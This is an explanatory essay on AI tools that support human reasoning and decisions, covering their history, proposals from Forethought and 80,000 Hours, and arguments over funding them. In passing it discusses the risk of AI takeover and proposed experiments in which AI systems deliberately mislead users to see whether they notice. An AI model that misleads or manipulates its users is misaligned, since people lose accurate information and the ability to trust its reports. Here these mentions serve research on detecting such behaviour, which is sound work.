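# AI aids for human reasoning and decision-making, and the case for funding them

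## What AI aids for reasoning are and where the idea came from

AI aids for reasoning are tools that use artificial intelligence to help people work out what is true, what is likely to happen and what to do. Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading and a health minister has four days to decide whether to close the country's schools. The minister's staff use one tool to gather the studies on school closures and infection, and another to forecast how many hospital beds the country will need next month if the schools stay open. They use a third to look for weak points in their draft decision. The teachers' union is threatening to strike, so they also use a tool that searches for terms the union and the ministry could both accept. The minister makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

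That last step is part of the definition. An AI aid is a tool that uses AI to help a person or group reason or decide, and leaves the decision with them. Software that automatically closed the schools whenever infections passed a threshold would not be an AI aid, even if it worked well.

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the most promising tools into two kinds. Epistemic tools, such as the minister's evidence search, forecast and critic, help people find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools help people with different aims reach agreements and keep them. The guide's examples include software that would check whether each side is complying with a deal, and methods for sharing one sensitive fact without exposing everything around it. The ministry and the union could agree on every infection figure and still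 want different things, in which case another epistemic tool would be of little use to them. But many disputes are about facts, so a single negotiation may need both kinds.

### Tools for each step of a decision

Another way to sort the tools is by the step of a decision they help with: observing, interpreting, predicting, choosing or agreeing. Software exists for every step, although some of it is still used only in research.

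Elicit, a research assistant from a company of the same name, helps with observing. It finds relevant papers, extracts the key information and organises it into concepts. By September 2023, more than 200,000 researchers were using it every month. The minister's staff could use it to assemble the closure studies.

Interpreting those studies is harder to hand over to AI. In one experiment from Microsoft's *Tools for Thought*, a research project on how AI might help people think better, 15 volunteers used AI to make sense of data in spreadsheets. The AI quickly found datasets and code snippets, and it suggested hypotheses the volunteers had not considered. The volunteers got stuck when they could not phrase a precise request or judge whether a long, vague answer was correct. A general chatbot can also help with interpretation. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, gives the example of asking ChatGPT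 to apply basic critical-thinking techniques to a news article, which produces a discussion of its possible fallacies and biases. Koon likes this use because it gives readers a way to examine the article without ruling on the facts, which avoids arguments about which sources to believe.

Elicit began as a tool for the predicting step. Ought (2020), the nonprofit that built it, offered it to forecasters to build probability distributions, track how their beliefs changed, work on forecasts together and get an alert when a forecast changed. A distribution shows the minister how likely each possible bed number is, which a single figure would hide.

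Whether to trust such a forecast depends partly on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy of them happen. Checking this requires ground truth, an independent fact to compare the answer with. Next month's hospital records will provide it for the bed forecast, but there is none for whether closing the schools was right, because nobody can see what would have happened if the minister had chosen otherwise, and even if they could, people would weigh lost schooling against illness differently. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, argues more generally that in many areas it is hard to say what good reasoning consists of, so epistemic tools are hard to assess and people may trust them too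 much or too little.

To help people make choices, Microsoft tried adding short critical remarks, or "provocations", to an AI system's suggestions for a shortlist. Among 24 participants, those who saw the remarks questioned and changed the suggestions more, and their shortlists varied more. This variety suggests that they were thinking for themselves, but it does not show that they chose better.

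Microsoft's CoExplorer is a modest prototype for helping people agree. It infers a meeting's goal from the text of the calendar invitation and asks the invitees to vote beforehand on what matters. During the call, it follows the conversation and proposes when to move to the next phase. The 26 professionals who tried it liked being able to spotlight disputed topics, but warned that automation they could not see might erode trust.

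The more ambitious tools are still proposals, many of them in Forethought's essay series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). In its sketch of automated negotiation, AI systems would bargain for each party while a neutral system, which both sides trust with confidential information, would look for a deal. The series also covers the steps before negotiation. "Provenance tracing" would let anyone looking at a claim see where it came from and how robust it is, and "ambient superforecasting" would answer queries, as a search engine does, with probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters.

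### Personal tools

Several of the proposals are for individual use. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the organisation itself labels rough, describes five "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools meant to help people make decisions closer to the best they are capable of. One is a news feed that picks what its user will still be glad to have read weeks later, and another is a tutor that builds a course around gaps in the user's knowledge. The other three deal with decisions more directly.

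"Deep briefing" would do the work of an expert chief of staff. The system starts with a short conversation about the decision and what matters to the user, and reads the user's email and other files for context. It then looks for precedents, works out who has a stake and how much power they hold, generates options and tests them for weak points. It produces a brief that gives a confidence level for each part. The user can open any part for more detail, or change an assumption and run the analysis again. Forethought names two obstacles. Much of what bears on a real decision is hard to put into words, and therefore to give to a machine. Language models also handle standard situations better than ones that depend on specific details, and a minister mostly faces decisions that depend on specific details.

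"Reflection scaffolding" is for decisions that go wrong for reasons other than missing information. It would work like a patient coach who lets the user do most of the talking, asks questions when they might help, and pushes back on things that seem wrong. It would keep an encrypted, locally stored psychological map of the user, and would refer anyone in a mental-health crisis to expert help. Such a tool is hard to classify as either epistemic or coordination, because it helps people find out what they want. Forethought also expects adoption to be a problem because the people with most to gain, particularly decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories, may be the least open to using it.

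The "guardian angel" would run in the background of a person's mail, chat and documents, looking for signs that the user is tired, rushed or about to do something they would regret. Depending on how serious the problem looks, it might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. A simple first version would be an email plug-in that flags an angry message and offers to rewrite it or delay sending it. The user could still send the original, which is why this counts as an AI aid. An optional feature that reports the problem to a trusted outsider is more of a borderline case. Forethought calls close relatives of these tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels". It adds that a guardian angel would have to be very reliable before people accepted it, because false alarms would be annoying.

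### Augmentation, automation and the ordinary chatbot

Augmentation means helping a person do a mental task, and automation means doing the task in that person's place. It is more useful to treat them as two ends of a scale than as separate categories. If a minister is deciding whether to close schools, software that closes them by itself is at the automation end. A tool that tells the minister to close them and gives its reasons, which Koon calls "recommend and defend", is slightly closer to augmentation. Koon prefers "pre-conclusive" tools, which might supply evidence for and against a view the minister is considering, or explain the trade-offs between options, but stop before the conclusion. A tool that only asks questions is at the augmentation end.

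Whether a tool automates or augments human work also depends on the task. A literature search tool automates finding papers and so augments a minister's decision-making.

Microsoft has compared two points on the scale. Its RecommendAI prototype gives direct suggestions, while ExtendAI asks users to write out their reasoning and then comments on it. In a simulated investment exercise with 21 people, ExtendAI led to more diversified portfolios, and participants found it more supportive of their reasoning, but it took more mental effort. RecommendAI offered more novel ideas, though these often did not match how participants were thinking about the problem. With so few people and no real money at stake, the experiment doesn't show which design is better, but it suggests that moving along the scale in either direction has drawbacks.

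Where a general chatbot falls on the scale depends on what the user asks of it and does with the answer. An official who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against closing the schools, and then weighs them, is using it as an AI aid. A minister who asks it whether to close the schools and signs whatever it recommends has handed over the decision. A press office that has it polish the announcement isn't using it for reasoning.

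Forethought accepts that chatbots already do part of what it sketches. A dedicated product might still have a better interface, learn from how coaches and analysts work, take in more of the user's situation, or measure its success by what users think on careful reflection. Forethought also says that a separate tool may add nothing, in which case it would make more sense to persuade the chatbot companies to improve their own products.

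Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to something outside one's head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, and is not a problem in itself. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong and one could have known better. Officials who let software do the arithmetic on hospital beds are offloading, but they are overrelying if they pass on its total without noticing that it contradicts admissions figures they already have. Koon warns that recommend-and-defend tools can lead to overreliance or to the opposite mistake, rejecting an AI's answer when it is right.

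### From the memex to Elicit

The idea is much older than the software. Vannevar Bush coordinated the work of some six thousand American scientists during the Second World War, and near its end he worried that research was piling up faster than anyone could use it. Bush (1945), in *As We May Think*, recalled that the world had lost Mendel's laws of genetics for a generation because the publication did not reach the few people capable of extending it. His remedy was the "memex", an imaginary desk with a library on microfilm, a keyboard and screens for reading. Its owner could link any two documents with a keystroke and build a "trail" through the material. In Bush's example, someone who wonders why the short Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades links an encyclopedia article to a history and then to textbooks on elasticity, and years later copies the whole trail for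 a friend. Bush thought that machines could take over repetitive thought, but that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute."

In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into a comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) therefore proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers do the routine work in between. He distinguished this from "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and left human operators to do whatever the machine could not.

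Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group which estimated that they could not do much problem solving of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he allowed that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

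Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined the project as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions. He imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk" that draws the hillside site from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart thought the machine was only one part of what needed improving. People extend their abilities through artifacts, language, methods and training, and he wanted researchers to treat a trained person together with all of these as a single system. On that view, a ministry that buys a forecasting tool but trains nobody to read a probability distribution has done only part of the job. He also recommended starting with tools for computer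 programmers, so that the quickest gains would help achieve the next ones.

Business schools took up the idea in a more practical form. In *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Power describes a 1966–67 experiment in which Michael Scott Morton had marketing and production managers plan the production of laundry equipment using a 21-inch screen, a light pen and a modem link to two mainframes. Scott Morton and Anthony Gorry then worked out where such systems belonged. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) complained that very few of companies' computer systems had much effect on how managers made decisions. They borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's division of problem solving into three phases: finding the problem, designing possible solutions and choosing among them. A computer can do the whole job if rules can govern every phase, as in reordering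 stock when demand and costs are well known. If no phase has such rules, it can only give access to data and display them usefully. Gorry and Morton saw the greatest potential for interactive systems in the decisions between those extremes.

This software became known as decision support systems. In the 1980s researchers extended it to groups, and the University of Arizona built a meeting room with 16 computer workstations around a U-shaped table. Power describes the first 15 years of research on computer models and financial planning systems as encouraging, but "certainly not uniformly positive".

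Machine learning revived the older ambition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded the nonprofit Ought to "leverage machine learning to help people think", as Open Philanthropy's grant page *Ought — General Support (2018)* puts it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, supported Ought as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. Stuhlmüller wanted a concrete vision of how transformative AI might benefit and empower people, one that others could criticise and improve. Transformative AI is AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ought first ran experiments in breaking reasoning into parts, then built Elicit. Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. Elicit had raised $9 million and taken on most of Ought's staff. Its stated mission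 is to scale up good reasoning, which it defines as reasoning that "reliably arrives at true beliefs and good decisions".

Between 2024 and 2026, the wider field came to be called "AI for epistemics", meaning work on making AI, and the people who use it, better at working out what is true. The 80,000 Hours guide's reading list includes an essay by the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the phrase in its title, and the guide mentions a fellowship at the Future of Life Foundation as a source of project ideas. 80,000 Hours counts only a handful of projects building AI tools for reasoning. The field also extends beyond tools. Forethought includes tests that would let people compare AI models for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy). These tests would apply to the general chatbots people already consult about decisions.

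## The case for funding them now

Supporters of AI aids mostly argue that the catastrophes people fear would, in most cases, be mistakes that hardly anyone wanted. They expect transformative AI to make such mistakes more harmful and leave less time to avoid them. AI could also make good judgement easier to obtain, but the tools for this may come too late unless somebody pays to speed up their development. And the tools and habits people adopt early may be hard to replace.

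Few people have set this argument out in detail, and they haven't worked independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Lukas Finnveden developed much of the argument in two essays, and he credits Carl Shulman with many of the ideas. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt then made the case for a wider range of tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), and the guide from 80,000 Hours draws heavily on their essay. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thank Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, for comments, and say that the Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work.

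### Mistakes nobody wanted

Finnveden's main concern is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he writes that the great majority of powerful people don't want this but many underestimate the risk, so most of the danger comes from "unforced errors". His estimate of the probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He thinks most of the risk of human extinction also comes from such errors, since nearly everyone in power wants to avoid extinction and could probably stop the few who don't.

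The estimate depends on what people would do once they had accurate beliefs. Finnveden expects that a government that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop the companies in its own country from racing each other. He is less sure about races between countries, but fairly optimistic that they would stop too if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20 per cent or more. Much of his remaining worry is about racers who understand the danger but carry on because they think takeover would be only about twice as bad for them as losing to a rival.

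This is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has a way to test it. It also assumes that everyone who matters already has good beliefs, which no tool could bring about alone. It is better read as an upper limit on what epistemic tools could do about takeover than as a forecast.

80,000 Hours makes the same point with more familiar cases. Institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, reacted poorly to early warnings about Covid-19, and rushed into wars that every side later regretted. The climate example supports epistemic tools less well, because scientists had already supplied the information. But 80,000 Hours also counts failures to act together. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they can't share information or make promises that the other side will believe. Coordination tools are meant to address problems like these.

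The pandemic offers a clearer example of a factual mistake. In a recorded conversation about the essay, Vaintrob recalls that schools kept their windows closed because people did not realise how much ventilation mattered. Vaintrob thinks even a partisan AI adviser could have improved policy a great deal, because no political party gains from its own voters dying.

### Higher stakes and less time

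80,000 Hours suggests that advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. At that rate, society would have six months to settle a question it would once have had five years for. Some of the questions would also be new. AI systems might develop weapons faster than anyone could study the risks, and countries might come close to war over who controls the technology. Forethought adds the questions of whether to give AI systems rights and how to divide up the resources of space.

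The worry is greatest if there is an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. In November 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought pointed out that recent evidence that powerful AI will arrive earlier also suggests such an explosion is more likely. If so, people have less time to prepare and will have less time to react.

Forethought accepts that technology might move so fast that even the best AI aids could not keep people informed. The tools are most valuable if events move too fast for people to follow unaided but slowly enough to follow with help, and nobody knows how wide that range of speeds is.

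### How AI could make good judgement cheap

The most obvious reason to expect AI to help is that it could make research labour cheaper. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden observes that society can already agree on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and that cheap, competent AI researchers could produce that much evidence on harder questions. His model is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people trust partly because it publishes its research in enough detail for others to check. An organisation using AI could do similar work on many more subjects. A minister deciding about schools could then get a thorough, checkable review of the evidence within the four days available.

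AI is also easier to experiment on than people are. A developer could train a model only on text written before a certain date and then ask it to predict what happened next, whereas a human expert can't forget the past three years. Finnveden calls this "past-casting" and wants to use it to learn which ways of reasoning lead to accurate long-range forecasts. This is difficult because websites update old articles, which reveals later events. To avoid this, one team of researchers used only a few sites with reliable dates, but that cut their system off from most of the web.

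Some forecasts look too far ahead for anyone to check them in time. For these, Finnveden suggests first experimenting with forecasts of the next one to 12 months. Researchers would find out and explain, in terms that people can understand, which arguments tend to work over those periods, then apply the lessons to longer-range forecasts. They would also have some AI systems mislead their users as subtly as possible, to see whether the users notice.

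The last advantage is more speculative. Finnveden thinks people could become far more confident that an AI is trying to find and report the truth than they usually can be about another person. He adds that in some cases this would require significant progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Without that confidence, the minister could easily order many investigations but would have no good reason to believe the reports.

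### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means trying to make protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. Suppose a method for checking compliance with an AI treaty becomes available in March, and the dangerous system the treaty would cover becomes possible in June. Governments then have three months to reach an agreement before anyone can build the system. If the dates are reversed, the world still has both technologies by the end of June, but for three months the dangerous system could be built without this method to check compliance.

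Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to uses of AI and focus on speeding up helpful ones. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives their reasons. Almost everyone will accept faster progress on a useful tool, and its builders don't need anyone's agreement to start. Slowing a dangerous technology means opposing people who want it, and if one developer stops, another may step in. They still think some efforts to slow dangerous technologies are worthwhile. Their approach resembles "def/acc", a movement to speed up technologies that defend society, but it is limited to AI and to existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

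This strategy only works for AI aids if AI's ability to reason about the world can advance separately from its other abilities. Finnveden distinguishes "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from "building", which includes writing code, designing robots, and research in AI and biology. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be better for understanding to get ahead, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* describes a similar aim, which is for people's ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than their ability to disrupt it.

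Finnveden gives four reasons for thinking that AI's ability to build things and its ability to understand the world could advance separately. Builders usually get better feedback, because a program runs or crashes, whereas a foreign policy's results may take years to appear. Building is also easier to model precisely with mathematics. It is more modular, so specialists can work on separate parts, while understanding a political crisis means combining messy evidence from many fields. And political bias is usually a bigger problem in understanding something than in building it.

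Finnveden accepts that all four have exceptions, and thinks feedback and mathematics matter most because they change how people should work. With quick feedback, an engineer can try ideas until one succeeds, or train a neural network that nobody understands. With good mathematics, a theory is often not too hard to check once someone has produced it. A diplomat has neither, and needs reasoning reliable enough to act on before seeing the results. Research into that kind of reasoning might therefore help diplomats much more than engineers.

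The same differences suggest that building will take the lead if nobody intervenes, because AI is easiest to train where a computer can check the answer. A reader commenting on the Forethought article *AI for epistemics* says this is already happening. In the commenter's experience, AI is improving rapidly at mathematics and coding but gives little help with philosophy, long-range strategy or economics, and it still can't be trusted to judge a paper in an unfamiliar field. Another reader expects language models' general reasoning to improve. These are impressions, but the first is consistent with Finnveden's reasons.

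Forecasting fits the pattern less neatly because it counts as understanding, yet events eventually show who was right. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that automated research will improve forecasting tools without severe problems over ground truth, and suggests that investors are probably already interested. Philanthropic money may therefore make more difference to tools for questions whose answers nobody can score, such as what people owe to future generations. But funders would also find it hardest to tell whether their money had worked for those tools.

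### Why supporters don't want to wait

Companies will build many of these tools if they can make money from them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this, and find it hard to imagine philanthropy bringing an important tool forward by decades. They think it might speed up profitable or fashionable uses of AI by only a few weeks or months, but could bring forward tools that are harder to imagine or less commercially appealing by many months or even years. 80,000 Hours contrasts forecasting for financial traders, which the market will probably supply, with tools for reasoning about ethics. Vaintrob also mentions government officials, who may need the tools but have little money to spend on technology.

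Supporters also point to the delay between developing a technology and turning it into a product that people use. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers had proved the mRNA technology behind Covid-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The comparison exaggerates the delay, since nobody could have made a vaccine against a virus that had not yet appeared. More preparation might still have shortened the wait once the pandemic began.

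The delay in AI aids increasingly comes from a lack of development work. Forethought says that two years earlier the main constraint was the quality of the underlying models. Now it is fairly confident that developers could make several very useful tools with existing models but haven't. As AI takes over more of the research and engineering, Forethought expects the constraints to change again, with more depending on computing power, on persuading people to trust the right tools, and on finding ways to tell whether a tool is accurate.

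Funders could pay for more than software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of bad decisions, which an AI could use to learn to spot errors, and creating tests for negotiation tools to give developers a target. Some people may need a better interface or stronger privacy before they will use a tool. Funders could also try to persuade AI companies and governments to devote computing power to this work. As AI does more research, computing power may increasingly determine which tools improve fastest.

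Much of this work will soon be obsolete. Finnveden warns about the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. He therefore prefers projects that improve as computing power becomes cheaper, such as having AI write many forecasting questions and check the answers later. He also favours experiments to find out which arguments lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. Those may need to start soon, because researchers can't run past-casting experiments, in which people predict past events, on people who already know what happened.

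A temporary advantage might still justify funding. Vaintrob gives the example of treaty-negotiation tools that would get their next major improvement in a month anyway. If AI is advancing quickly, that improvement could be very large, and having it a month early could matter a great deal during a crisis. Finnveden also sees no guarantee that AI will be able to help solve the hardest problems of advanced AI before it causes them. This weakens one of the best reasons not to work on those problems today, which is that AI may help solve them later.

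### Why early choices might last

The argument so far is for having the tools in time for particular decisions, but Forethought also thinks the first few years could affect how well people reason for much longer. People with good information and good tools are better at recognising which new tools are reliable, so they tend to acquire better ones, while those with bad information may reject the sources that would correct it. Forethought's historical examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which better methods helped people find still better ones, and cults that make members cut off friends and relatives who ask questions.

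AI adds feedback loops of its own. Developers train new models partly on the output of earlier ones, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early products also shape what users expect, which affects what companies can sell later. People who are used to an assistant that always sounds certain may not want one that expresses doubt.

Other forces pull the other way. Deceiving a whole society takes work and willing accomplices, and it provokes opposition. Keeping standards high also takes work, and people tend to relax when things are going well. Institutions adapt too, and readers who have been fooled often enough stop trusting the source and look for another way to check. These forces have helped keep societies from drifting very far in either direction.

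Forethought expects AI to weaken both limits. A government that once needed thousands of censors and propagandists, who could refuse or resign, could use software instead. Automated fact-checking wouldn't be limited by human fatigue, so improvement could also continue for longer. And AI could change what people and institutions see and hear much faster than they can adapt. Even so, some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to predict, and people don't believe everything they're told, especially when they can check it against the facts or reports from abroad. Forethought worries that AI could make such checks harder.

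Finnveden also argues that timing matters because reputations take years to build, so an organisation that people will need to trust in a crisis should start well before it. He points to the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s to give Congress non-partisan estimates. In a survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that its forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed.

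The other reason is that nobody yet knows which side AI's findings will support in many political disputes. Both sides may endorse a method of inquiry while each expects to be proved right. Once its findings go against one side, that side has a motive to call the method unreliable.

Finnveden thinks the case that habits of thought persist is weaker than the case that good reasoning matters. That seems right, because the historical examples show that good and bad habits can sustain themselves but not how often they do, and cults also lose members. Strong persistence would also make a bad start more harmful, since people might keep trusting an early tool that didn't deserve it.

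### Making seizures of power harder

Some catastrophes are deliberate. In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, Hadshar (2026) argues that AI aids could help prevent these too, because a small group trying to take over a country usually needs many other people to misunderstand what is happening.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, writes that control of information has historically played a significant part in coups and in the gradual weakening of democracies. One study she cites found that freedom of expression and the freedoms of civil society usually decline first, although other scholars think that would-be autocrats start with the courts or other checks on the executive. Another researcher describes a coup as a coordination game in which officers and officials try to guess which side everyone else will join, and whoever controls the news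 can influence their guesses.

If every citizen correctly understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to win a referendum or a parliamentary majority for taking power from voters, unless the voters would really benefit. Judges and legislators would also be more likely to resist, because they respond to public opinion. Hadshar acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful executive could still go ahead despite being unpopular, or make a deal with powerful private interests against the public. In the first case, she asks why people who understood the danger wouldn't have organised against it earlier.

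The tools could be useful even if not every citizen uses them. Journalists could investigate more with AI that searches public records and satellite images, and lawyers and economists could give better advice if they could trace where a claim came from. Hadshar also argues that building tools doesn't require new legislation, and that this approach could still work if governments and AI companies became hostile to regulation. A funder who supports both tools and policy work is less likely to see both fail at once.

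Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately gave only the favourable case. The note's weakest point may be its assumption that people who understand their interests will act on them. A citizen who sees exactly what a president is doing may still not protest, out of fear or because they expect nobody else to turn up.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster caused by misjudgement, and that a certain AI aid would cut this risk by a tenth if it were ready in time. Suppose also that funding raises the chance of its being ready by 2 percentage points, from 40 to 42 per cent. The reduction in the probability of disaster is

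0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The 2 percentage points are the amount by which the grant raises the chance that the tool arrives before the crucial decision. A simple model shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose that the decision is equally likely to fall in any of the next 100 months, and that the tool will arrive during that period even without the grant. If funding brings the tool forward by two months, there is a 2% chance that the decision falls within those two months. If the decision must come within 50 months, the chance is 4%. This is why supporters who expect AI to advance quickly care so much about small gains in speed.

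Because the three inputs are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The input that matters most is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values. The table varies one input at a time, and its ranges are only illustrative.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster through misjudgement | 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
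| Share of that risk the tool removes | 2% | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Added chance that the tool is ready in time | 0.1 points | 1 in 200,000 | 10 points | 1 in 2,000 |

The result depends mainly on how much sooner funding makes a tool available. In the 100-month model, this ranges from about three days, which is plausible if a company was about to release the same product, to ten months, which is plausible for a tool that nobody else wants to build. Even someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should give nothing to a project that funding would not speed up. If the tool would mislead its users, the share of risk it removes is negative, so releasing it sooner does harm.

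Whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a disaster is worth funding depends on how much the grant costs and how many people the disaster would kill. If a grant costs $10 million and the disaster would kill a million people, the grant saves 100 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the expected cost is $12.50 per life saved. Supporters who worry mainly about extinction can therefore accept long odds that would put off other donors, but they have to rely on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

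### How much, and how soon

Even people who expect transformative AI soon disagree about when to spend. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill discusses saving money until it can buy the work of AI researchers on whatever the donor chooses. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft of his argument estimated that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable funding, thinks the figure should be 30 to 50 per cent, partly because it expects the supply of philanthropic money to grow faster than investments in AI. Their dispute is about giving in general, but waiting makes little sense for an AI aid that has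 to be ready before the intelligence explosion.

Supporters also differ over how many people should do the work. 80,000 Hours would like perhaps a few hundred more, preferably people with good judgement who are comfortable starting their own projects. It ranks the field below its top problems because there are few jobs and nobody is sure which projects will help. It adds that Forethought is more optimistic and may be right.

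Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that around 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful applications of AI now, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. They argue that many people can build tools at the same time, whereas people in politics tend to compete for a few positions of influence. Their percentages also include work on automating AI safety research, computer security and the detection of new diseases, which 80,000 Hours counts separately, so the difference between the two groups' views on AI aids may be smaller than the difference between their figures.

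## The case for leaving it to the market or spending the money elsewhere

Supporters of early funding assume that a grant affects how soon a tool arrives, that people in power will act on what they learn from the tool, and that AI should help people think instead of thinking for them. Critics dispute all three assumptions. Several are successful forecasters or build forecasting software, so they aren't hostile to the aim of improving human reasoning.

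### Companies will build the tools anyway

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company is about to release a good evidence-search tool, funding another one has very little counterfactual impact, even if many people use it.

AI forecasting can bring in commercial money quickly, and founders who earn high returns from it don't need donations. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, where people bet on future events. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25 per cent.

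The "bitter lesson" that Finnveden warns about makes the objection stronger. The computer scientist Richard Sutton coined the term in 2019 for the tendency of more computing power to beat built-in human expertise. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built around what grandmasters know. Built-in expertise usually helps at first, which is why researchers keep adding it.

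Most specialised forecasting systems are general models inside a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start helper programs. A scaffold contains the kind of human expertise Sutton warned about. For instance, its designers might make the model start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects future forecasting systems to use base rates too, but without a fixed sequence of steps. A company that trains a better general model may produce such a system without trying to build a forecaster.

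Metaculus, a forecasting website, once estimated that a good scaffold was equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), by November 2026 ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems, which equalled or beat the best human forecasters. A developer can move a scaffold to each new model, so the lead may last longer than six months. But it shrinks if new models can do unaided what old ones needed the scaffold to do, so a donor who spends a year building a scaffold may gain no lead from it.

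80,000 Hours accepts that people usually have less impact when they work on something companies already want to build. It replies that having a tool even a few months early could matter a great deal. It also argues that a tool that a rival soon overtakes can attract investors or teach other developers something, which may bring forward later tools.

Companies also build what paying customers want, which may be of little use to anyone else. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, estimates that people bet about $500 billion a year on prediction markets, and complains that the public gets odds on basketball players' performances and on the price of bitcoin five minutes ahead. One reader of the post gives the example of how many chickens farmers will keep in cages with and without meat grown from cells, a question few gamblers would care about. Another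 points out that some institutions would use forecasts but have no authority to pay for them.

Companies can close gaps like these. Prediction markets have mostly avoided conditional questions, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths, because they have to refund the bets if the condition never comes true and because sports attract more customers. But Alexander notes that three AI forecasting companies now offer conditional forecasts as a standard feature. A donor who had paid for such a product would have been competing with all three. But a nonprofit, the Forecasting Research Institute, is the one testing whether the forecasts are any good.

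Funders therefore have to guess which projects will still matter in a few years. Finnveden suggests favouring projects that improve as computing gets cheaper, and asking whether somebody richer already wants to do the work. He would leave AI companies to work out how to train models on AI-generated text and how to keep models working on long tasks, because the companies have huge incentives to do both. He also has little enthusiasm for narrow tools, such as one that automatically finds and combines randomised trials of medical treatments, though that tool might help a minister in a pandemic. 80,000 Hours adds that funders should look for work that the market underfunds and whose results would be hard to misuse.

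One project that does well on these tests is running small trials to check whether training a model on its text in date order makes it worse. By saving copies during such training, a developer could produce a series of models that each know nothing after a certain date, which past-casting requires. But the developer has to choose this method before an expensive training run begins, and is unlikely to risk it unless the trials have already shown that it does no harm. Few customers would ask for those trials, and nobody can run them at the last minute.

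Finnveden sees some value even in work that soon becomes obsolete. The people who did it can go on to improve later models, and an impressive demonstration might persuade AI companies and governments to prepare. He isn't sure demonstrations would have this effect, because people may judge AI by how clever the latest model seems overall. Funders should be wary of this defence, since the backers of almost any failed project could say that it trained people and raised awareness.

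### Better information rarely changes decisions

Suppose funders find a tool that no company would build, and it works perfectly. It might still change nothing.

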